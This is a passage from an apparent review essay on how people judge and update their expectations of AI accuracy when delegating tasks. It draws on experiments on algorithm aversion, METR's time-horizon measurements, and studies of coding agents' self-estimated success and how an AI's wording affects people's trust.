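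After seeing the understandable mistakes, 49% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% after seeing the strange ones. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy also fell 80% further after strange mistakes. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of those who saw understandable mistakes used the chatbot, compared with 1.3% of those who saw strange ones, but these were only about 15 and 6 people.

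Dewey was the same chatbot in both groups, and users rated most of its answers as very useful, so the people who saw strange errors were more pessimistic about an equally good product. But they had no way of knowing that. The experiment didn't measure whether chatbots that make strange errors also tend to make more errors overall, so it can't tell us whether a strange error is generally a bad sign.

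### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, looked at a much wider range of questions than maths problems, which all draw on roughly one skill. They tried to estimate from data what they call the human generalization function, the rule by which people go from seeing an AI's answer to one question to expecting how it will do on another.

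Their participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A correct answer about a TV sitcom, for example, has no obvious bearing on arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux think their own model can accommodate this if people think of the AI as having a separate ability in each broad subject.

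Because most pairs were uninformative, the researchers trained a small language model called BERT to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and collected more of those. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, the final model ranked the first higher about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the observed answer was right. The model also predicted that people revise their expectations more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

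People can be quite wrong when they generalize from one AI answer to another. In one logic puzzle, members of a soccer team keep swapping positions, and Llama-2, a 2023 model, correctly worked out where Claire ended up. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle about Alice, which it got wrong.

### Can a better model do worse?

Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. The first can do only arithmetic, while the second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. She works out that the first model is only good for arithmetic, so she gives it just those 100 questions, and it answers them all correctly. She sees the second model do well at arithmetic and multivariable calculus, assumes it can do single-variable calculus too, and gives it all 300 questions.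 It gets 200 right and 100 wrong.

The second model can do everything the first can, and it gives her more right answers. But she also asks it questions it can't answer, because she expects it to get them right. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, she was better off with the first model.

To test whether real models show this pattern, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to model people's expectations and compared them with the answers of eight language models. If $b$ is people's expectation that a model will answer a question correctly, the question scores $b$ when the model does and $\alpha(1-b)$ when it doesn't, so $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong answers. They then divided the average score by its highest possible value. Each $\alpha$ corresponds to a user who relies on the AI only when her expectation is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. Three of the eight models showed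 the pattern.

| Model | Threshold 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at thresholds of 50% and 90%, and the worst at 99%. Alpaca, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

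I don't think the table shows quite that much. At the 99% threshold, if a model gets a fifth of the questions wrong, those questions carry about 96% of the weight. The score is then close to people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong, which is about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. Having fewer wrong answers barely improves GPT-4's score. The result suggests that people would be very slightly less suspicious of GPT-4's mistakes, but a gap of about one point, from 500 sampled pairs of questions, is weak evidence even for that. It doesn't follow that a cautious user would end up with more wrong answers from GPT-4. The expectations are also modelled, based on a single observed answer from an unnamed AI, and nobody in the study chose which questions to delegate. The calculus example still shows that a better model can do worse, but not how often that happens.

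### Watching an AI at work

A delegator who is monitoring an agent can see how the current task is going as well as how past ones turned out. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people predict an outcome from watching part of a task. In a Zurich laboratory, 119 students played 30 rounds of a video game in which the player lands a spaceship on the moon. They then watched the first half to three quarters of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human player, and predicted whether each would succeed. The researchers had chosen recordings in which the AI and the human were equally successful.

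The students were about 9 percentage points less accurate at predicting the AI's landings than the human's. When they knew who was flying, they foresaw 66% of the human's failed landings and 54% of the AI's. Overall, they predicted about 59% of the AI's landings correctly, compared with the 60% they would have got by always answering "success", though someone who always expects success would never intervene.

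The gap was about as large when participants didn't know whether a person or the AI was flying, so the label "AI" can't explain it. Kandul and colleagues attribute it to the AI's flying style. People try to steady the ship above the landing pad and then descend. The AI tended to come down outside the pad and slide across the ground onto it, which presumably looks like a failed landing until the ship reaches the pad.

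The students also didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. They estimated about the same accuracy for both, and the estimate was roughly right for the AI. Students who landed 10 percentage points more of their own ships were about 2 points more confident in their predictions, but no more accurate. If this carries over to coding, an expert programmer might be more confident than a novice about when an agent is going wrong, but no better at telling. This evidence comes from one game with an unusual flying style, though, and most of the students could hardly land the ship.

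### Does projection still mislead people?

Newer models have long since replaced ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2, and the success rates above shouldn't be taken as a guide to current AI. The experiments are mainly evidence about people, who change more slowly. They do change, however, and Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalize differently as they get to know language models better. (How expectations change with experience, including the loss of confidence after errors known as algorithm aversion, is a separate question.)

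How much projection misleads people now depends mostly on whether the same things are hard for people and for AI. In some areas they seem to be, and *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports this for content moderation dilemmas. The research on train operation also found that people can often predict which images an AI will misclassify, although some of its mistakes still baffle them.

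The mismatch persists on other tasks. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on the small chores that economists use to make people exert effort in experiments. The models reliably solved addition problems, which economists regard as demanding, but struggled to count the zeros in a large grid, which takes a person only patience. They also tended to alter special characters and spaces when copying text, a silent failure that a delegator wouldn't think to look for. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that our intuitions about how AI performance carries over between tasks are still badly wrong, because the models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as noticing that an approach isn't working. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers who use language models to simulate people may make the same mistake, expecting a model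 that matches human answers on one task to match them on related ones.

Suppose an AI now solves 98% of the problems that are easiest for people and 75% of the hardest. Someone with the expectations from the 2023 experiment, 90% and 65%, would underestimate it by 8 to 10 points, but projection would still help her rank the problems correctly and check the hardest first. If the AI instead solves nearly all the hard problems and fails at a few easy chores, she will check the hard ones first and find few failures, which she may take as a reason to check less.

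If the tasks that are hard for people were usually also hard for AI, projecting human difficulty onto AI would be a decent rule for most tasks, but the exceptions would be more dangerous. These tasks look too easy to need checking, and the rarer the failures, the longer a user would take to come across one. Finding out how much this matters today would require measuring people's expectations and a current model's success on the same tasks, as Dreyfuss and Raux did with ChatGPT 3.5.

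## How do expectations change with experience?

When an AI does the same kind of task many times, people can count its successes instead of reasoning from one task to another. Biswas and colleagues tested how well people do this by giving 240 US adults a simulated AI assistant. The participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

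Each participant did ten rounds of each task, in an order that varied between people. In every round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. Finally, they estimated the chance that the AI would be right in the next round.

### One update by hand

The researchers used the Beta-Binomial model to judge whether people changed their expectations too much or too little. The model treats an expectation as a tally of imaginary past results, and each real result adds one to the tally. Someone who expects the AI to be right 70% of the time might start with 3.5 successes out of 5. If the AI's first answer is wrong, the tally becomes 3.5 out of 6 and the expectation should drop to about 58%; if the answer is right, the tally becomes 4.5 out of 6 and the expectation should rise to 75%.

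Write $m$ for her expectation before the $t$-th result, $n_0$ for the size of her starting tally, and $f$ for the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Bayes' rule then moves her expectation by

$$\frac{f-m}{n_0+t}.$$

For the wrong first answer, this is (0 − 0.70)/(5 + 1), a fall of 11.7 points. How far her expectation should move depends on how firmly she held her first opinion. With a starting tally of 50 instead of 5, the same wrong answer should lower it by only about 1.4 points. Biswas and colleagues therefore asked participants, before each task, what they would expect after one right answer and after one wrong one, and calculated each person's starting tally, $n_0$, from the replies.

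On average, people moved in the right direction but only 0.52 times as far as the formula prescribes. The person in the example would go from 70% to about 64% after the wrong answer, instead of 58%. If she kept moving at that rate, she would still be a long way off after ten rounds:

| AI's right answers out of 10 | Bayesian expectation | Expectation at 0.52 of each step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 56% |
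| 6 | 63% | 67% |
| 9 | 83% | 77% |

The main estimate uses fewer than half of the 7,200 rounds, because many participants' answers to the hypothetical questions failed the researchers' quality checks, for example by expecting more of the AI after it made a mistake. Looser inclusion rules gave similar estimates, from 0.47 to 0.49. Imprecise answers to the hypothetical questions could explain some of the shortfall, since they would make people look slower to adjust than they are. The benchmark also comes from those answers, so the result partly means that people changed their expectations less than they had said they would.

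### Starting the next task

Participants also carried their expectations from one task to the next. When a participant's expectation was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next, or about 4 in a simpler statistical model. Unlike human projection, this carryover doesn't require people to have a view about which tasks are hard.

Some of this link might only reflect general optimism, since participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation began each task with expectations about 8 points higher. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's starting expectations on the next one, which general optimism can't explain because the researchers varied the order of the tasks. Accuracy predicted those expectations only when the statistical model left out the expectations people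 had stated earlier.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. Participants used the same assistant throughout, and if a real assistant fails at most grammar questions, a user has some reason to doubt its travel plans. Carry-over was useless in this experiment because the researchers had fixed the three accuracies in advance, and participants couldn't know this.

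When people update slowly, a bad starting point lasts longer. Suppose two people end their first task at 56% and 77%, as in the first and last rows of the table, and then start travel planning about 6 points apart. If both have a starting tally of 5 and update at 0.52 times the Bayesian rate, they will still be about 4 points apart after watching the same ten results.

### Seeing an algorithm err

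Slow updating seems to conflict with a well-known finding that people give up on algorithms too quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well MBA students had done, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Participants first saw the results of the model's forecasts, their own forecasts, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or a human's.

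People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's on the student task and almost twice as large on the airline task. Yet in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it beat the human, though in one study that difference could have been due to chance. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce the number of people who bet on the human.

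Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. But participants' estimates of how often each would succeed seem to show a rather different pattern.

| | People who had seen no results | People who had seen that forecaster's results | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model within 5 percentiles of the student's rank | 47% | 28% | 18% |
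| Participant within 5 percentiles | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| States the model ranks exactly, out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| States the participant ranks exactly, out of 50 | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

People who had seen the model's results expected less of it, but still too much. On the airline task, experience halved both the number of exact answers people expected from the model and the number they expected from themselves. On the student task, a fall from 47% to 28% after 15 forecasts isn't a wild overreaction, since it is roughly what Bayes' rule gives for someone with a starting tally of about nine.

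On one measure, people did become too pessimistic. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no results expected the model to miss by 5.1 ranks on average, while those who had seen both forecasters' results expected it to miss by 6.5. It actually missed by about 4.3.

### Before seeing it err

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people who have not seen an adviser's track record rely more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from other people. In one experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, all received the same nearly correct advice that he weighed 163 pounds, and guessed again. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, and those who believed it came from other people moved 30%. At those rates, a first guess of 143 pounds would rise to 152 in the first group and 149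 in the second.

The same thing happened when people forecast songs' chart positions and how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

Logg and colleagues point out that the two findings are compatible because their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the earlier studies, people who had seen no results also preferred the model or were indifferent.

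### Too slow or too fast?

How much an expectation changes depends partly on how high it was beforehand. A high expectation should fall a long way after a failure and rise only a little after a success. If someone expects a 90% success rate and gives that expectation as much weight as five observations, one failure should lower it by 15 points, while one success should raise it by less than 2. So a sharp loss of confidence after a rare mistake doesn't show that someone has overreacted.

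Inflated expectations can't fully explain algorithm aversion. Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues also expected far too much of people, yet seeing people's results didn't put them off betting on a human. In the first airline study, those who had seen the model perform said on average that it had done about as well as they expected, though they may have forgotten how much they had expected.

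The type of error can matter too, as it did for the parents who lost confidence in a chatbot after strange mistakes. But it doesn't explain these results very well, because the model and the humans made the same type of error, a number that was too high or too low, and the model's errors were smaller. People may still have drawn different conclusions from the two sets of errors, since they rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that were true, a human's past errors would be less useful for predicting future ones. But in the study where everyone saw both forecasters, people's average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles in the practice rounds to 28.6 in the paid ones.

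People are less willing to choose an AI over themselves than over someone else. In Logg and colleagues' airline task, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. In another of their experiments, 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who had received the algorithm's advice. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model err made people less willing to choose it even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. People's confidence in their own judgment therefore affects how many choose the algorithm at first, but it can't be the only reason fewer choose it after seeing it err.

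A small change in expectations can also reverse a choice between two similar options. On the student task, people who had seen no results expected the model to beat them by 10 points. Those who had seen only the model's results expected it to do about 4 points worse than them, because they had learned about its errors but not their own. They thought they would get 33% of forecasts within 5 percentiles, but people managed only 14%. Similarly, a developer who reviews all of an agent's patches but never has anyone review hers learns much more about the agent's errors than about her own.

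That doesn't explain the choices of people who had seen both sets of results. On average, they expected the model to do better than themselves on the student task, 37% to 32%, yet they were less willing to bet on it than people who had seen nothing. In the larger airline study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Some of the aversion therefore seems to come from how people feel about relying on something they have watched make mistakes, and not from how well they expect it to perform.

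Telling people an AI's record directly may help. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalyzed the data behind a claim that people always prefer a human medical provider to an AI. People preferred the human when both had equally good records, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew its record was better. Participants in the forecasting studies had to work out how the records compared from 10 or 15 pairs of forecasts.

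So the evidence doesn't show that people's expectations change at a single speed. When people state a probability for the AI alone, they tend to adjust it too little. When they choose between an algorithm and a human, they can give up on the algorithm even after seeing it outperform the human.

### Does long use correct expectations?

People in the experiments above saw the right answer after every round, which often doesn't happen at work. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a randomised trial it ran with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They had forecast that AI would speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

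Working through the tasks didn't correct the developers' view. According to METR, the 16 developers thought afterward that AI had made them roughly 20% faster, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

The trial measured time saved, not whether the AI succeeded, so it doesn't test expectations in the sense used so far. A developer could know quite accurately how often an AI's code is right and still misjudge how long it takes to write prompts, wait and fix the result. Time saved is also harder to learn about from experience, because a developer may see a patch fail but never sees how long the same task would have taken her without AI.

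The slowdown result is out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks developers were probably getting a larger speed-up by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

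The main reason is that developers who expected a lot from AI no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks the missing tasks and people make its estimates too low.

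Developers outside the experiment face the same difficulty. As a developer comes to expect more from AI, she does fewer tasks without it, so she has less to compare it with and fewer chances to find out if she is wrong about how much time it saves.

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who had used AI for programming for 19 months on average. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI had increased the *value* of their work were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Looking back, respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. That estimate doesn't strictly contradict the trial, because it comes from different people and concerns value, while the trial measured time.

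People who had used AI tools for longer reported larger gains. They may have become better at using them, but people who gain more are also more likely to keep using them, and survey data can't show which explanation is right. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, but they may also have overcorrected or do different work. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

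METR reached most of the survey's respondents by email or through its contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. The survey is better evidence of what heavy users believe than of whether those beliefs are correct.

Experience also becomes outdated when the AI improves. Suppose a developer with a starting tally of 5 and an expectation of 70% has watched an agent succeed at 70 of 100 tasks. The company then replaces it with one that succeeds 90% of the time, and she sees 18 successes in the next 20 tasks. If she adds these to the old tally, she will expect about 73%. If she had kept only her original tally of 5, she would expect 86%. The 100 earlier tasks, which made her estimate of the old agent reliable, now keep her estimate of the new one too low.

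Developers who misjudge the average gain from AI may still know roughly which tasks benefit most. In METR's second experiment, developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI before it was randomly assigned to one condition or the other. A reanalysis of the public data found that AI cut the time by about 12% on tasks where they had forecast a saving of at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. This is weak evidence, because the analyst tried several ways of dividing the tasks, chose one that gave a larger difference, and reported no margin of error. If the difference is real, the developers were a little like delegator C, who ranked tasks well but gave the wrong probabilities. They could correct their forecasts with a record of measured times, but they would have to keep doing some of the tasks they expect AI to speed up most without it, for comparison.

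## How far do test results and the AI's own statements help predict success?

When a company replaces its agent, the developer's record of the old one loses much of its value. Until she builds a new record, she can look up the new agent's public test results, ask it how likely it is to succeed, and read how it describes its own work.

### The time-horizon curve

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is probably the best-known public measurement of what AI agents can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Like human projection, it uses a task's difficulty for people to estimate its difficulty for an AI, but METR measures both and can check how well the estimate holds.

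METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Professionals do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent makes six attempts at each task, a program scores them, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success (the chance of success over the chance of failure) by $2^b$.

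Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, then $(186/960)^b = 0.25$, so $b$ is about 0.84 and each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

| Time the task takes a person | Chance of success on this curve |
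|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |

The developer could use the curve to turn her checking rule into a rule about task length. With the original figures, checking was worthwhile when $p$ was below about 0.91, so she would check tasks that take a person more than about an hour. If a missed failure would lose her 2,000 minutes, the threshold would be about 0.99, and she would check any task that takes a person more than about 4 minutes.

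The second cut-off is much less certain than the first. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of the same model at 4 hours, which makes $b$ equal to 1. That barely changes the estimated success rate on an eight-hour task (67% instead of 64%), but it moves the 99% cut-off from about 4 minutes to about 10. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a 50% success rate shows little about reliability. He is right for a delegator deciding what to leave unchecked, because her decision depends on the part of the curve with the least data.

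### How exact is the curve?

The 16-hour figure is a lower bound because the test set has too few hard tasks. METR warns that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with this set, and the version that METR (2026) released in January has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

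The human times are uncertain too. METR couldn't get a usable time from human attempts for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. On the illustrative curve, the chance of success could then be from 47% to 78% on an eight-hour task, but only from 90% to 97% on a 30-minute task. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, so the trend is more certain than any one model's horizon, which is the figure a delegator needs.

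Task length also predicts success better in some ranges than in others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty does rise this way over most of the range, but tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Knowing that a bug would take 25 minutes rather than 5 should therefore hardly change the developer's expectation. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's did, though much of the gain came from older AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. They also see no reason why the pattern must continue on tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours.

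### One number for many tasks

An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. According to METR, its performance falls between having a 50% chance on every such task and always solving half of them but never the rest. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

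A delegator who gives all these tasks a 50% chance is like delegator A, who was well calibrated but couldn't tell the good work from the bad. Her Brier score is 0.25. Someone who knew which third each task belonged to would score about 0.08 if the mixed tasks succeed half the time, but most of that improvement requires information that human time can't provide.

This split into thirds also matters when deciding whether to run the agent again. A task from this group has about a 50% chance of success on the first attempt. If that attempt fails, the task probably belongs to the third that always fails, and a second attempt has only about a 17% chance of success. If the first attempt succeeds, the chance of succeeding again on the same task rises to about 83%.

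Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. When an AI attempted a task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each attempt were an independent draw at the probability the curve gives. A developer who reruns a failed agent five times and takes the one patch that passes has reason to be wary, because the patch may be a rare success on a hard task or may pass the tests without solving the task.

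### From test tasks to her own

METR's task times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so they are closer to a new hire's times than to those of the developer, who knows the code. She would need 35 minutes to fix the login bug, which gives a predicted chance of success of 94% on the curve. If a newcomer would need about three hours, the prediction is 80%. Under her checking rule, she would merge the patch unread at 94% but read it at 80%, so her decision depends on whose time she uses.

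The tasks also differ from ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of differences: software can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom tight, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. It is better evidence about whether an agent can fix a well-specified bug, but most of the differences would still make agents look more successful than they would be in ordinary work. METR reports that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. The curve counts work that passes automatic scoring as a success even if it has some other flaw that makes it a silent failure for the delegator.

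In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of its own researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The Mythos Preview curve gives success rates of about 80% at three hours and 70% at six, although it describes an older model.

Some of the shortfall comes from measuring against people who know the work. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also calculates that the task lengths projected for current models from METR's benchmark are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. He notes that an expert might be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, but even a tenfold adjustment would leave the projections three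 or four times too long.

Naam's figure of 16 minutes is higher than the one OpenAI reported because he adjusts for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible, and for faults in the agents' tools. The adjustment makes sense for judging how capable an AI is. But a delegator needs to predict how the agent will do on her own tasks, and if she describes some of them badly, it will still fail them, so the unadjusted rate is closer to what she needs.

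She also has to decide whether "success" includes her help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, covering OpenAI's September figures, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An expectation based on all successes would be far too high for a developer who plans to leave the agent unattended.

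The kind of work may be a better guide than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that serve its models. Their success rate was only 11 points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones. The kinds of work may also differ in length, so these figures don't fully separate the effect of one from the other. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends in areas such as self-driving and computer use, and METR now expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In some areas, how long a task takes people hardly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. As examples, Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's results on video understanding and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues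 on a broad range of economic tasks.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a November update in which METR added much longer, more open-ended tasks that are harder to score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Rapid gains in coding are therefore a poor reason to expect more of an AI on work whose answers are hard to check.

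The developer can start with a public curve, preferably one for her kind of work that has a newcomer's time on the horizontal axis. She can't use it to predict which of two three-hour bugs the agent will fix, so she might ask the agent.

### Asking the agent

Kaddour and colleagues gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems from real projects that typically require changes to several files. They had separate agents, running on the same models, estimate the chance that each attempt would succeed. Some agents saw only the task and the existing code. Some saw the attempt a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Others read the finished patch and judged whether it was correct, some with instructions to look for bugs first. None could run the tests.

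| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate from the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Discrimination before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination from the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

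The discrimination figures are the probability that a successful attempt gets a higher estimate than a failed one, and guessing would score 0.5. The Brier scores are just as poor. The best score for estimates made before or after the work was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from estimating 50% every time.

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made from the patch, even though the agent reading the patch had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from how hard the task was. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of successfully adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, because the job needed an exact internal name that was hard to find without outside documentation. An agent that saw the patch judged its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. However,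 the differences between the two kinds of estimate are small and the confidence intervals are wide (0.49 to 0.78 for Claude's 0.64), so the order could be due to chance.

Tracking the agents' confidence during an attempt didn't help much either. Their confidence usually fell as the work went on, in Claude's case from an average of 58% to 17%, but it fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. A developer who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would stop many attempts that would have succeeded.

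Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates, which was bound to improve calibration on tasks this hard. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad patches, so the developer could get the same benefit by lowering the original estimates herself. Gemini's and Claude's fell further for bad patches, although neither result was statistically significant. The search sometimes found real bugs. On one patch for a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer estimated 85%, while the one looking for bugs noticed that another part of the code would drop the new field and estimated 25%. Looking for bugs took about twice as many steps and cost $0.52 a patch instead of $0.23.

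Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, because they often agree on a wrong prediction. Before the work, all three agreed on whether an attempt would succeed (counting estimates above 50% as "yes") for 87% of tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

A discrimination of 0.64 still helps the developer choose which tasks to check. In the earlier example, 20 of the hundred tasks were failures. If the estimates for successes and failures follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, she will find 6 or 7 of those failures by checking the 20 tasks with the lowest estimates. Delegator A found about 4 by checking at random, and delegator B found 16.

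The size of the overconfidence depends on the tasks. Most of the average estimates in the table are between 60% and 80%, which would have been close to the truth on problems where the agents succeeded 70% of the time. A newer model could therefore appear to have learned to judge itself when it has only become better at programming. So the averages in the table shouldn't be applied to current models, and a test of self-knowledge in a newer model must also measure discrimination.

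In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut also found every model they tested overconfident, though most ranked tasks by their chance of success better than random guessing would. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this ranking, with the partial exception of the Claude family. On longer tasks, several models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall. In both studies, the percentages models stated were too high on hard tasks.

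### What the wording does to the reader

Agents seldom state their confidence as a percentage unless someone asks. The developer usually gets a patch with a paragraph explaining it, and forms her expectation from that. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared what people concluded from such explanations with the model's internal probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each option when it picks an answer, and these probabilities can be informative even if the text never mentions them.

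Participants read a model's answer to a multiple-choice or short-answer question, with its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. With the models' default explanations, participants overestimated the answers' accuracy. The models' internal probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than participants' estimates did, so the explanations left out useful information about the models' reliability.

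Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A developer who takes a long, careful-sounding summary as evidence of careful work may be making the same mistake. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that low-confidence answers sounded uncertain, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

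The way an AI words its doubt can affect how much people rely on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with access to answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people were less confident in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had effects in the same direction, but they were weaker and not statistically significant. People still accepted some wrong answers that came with a first-person warning.

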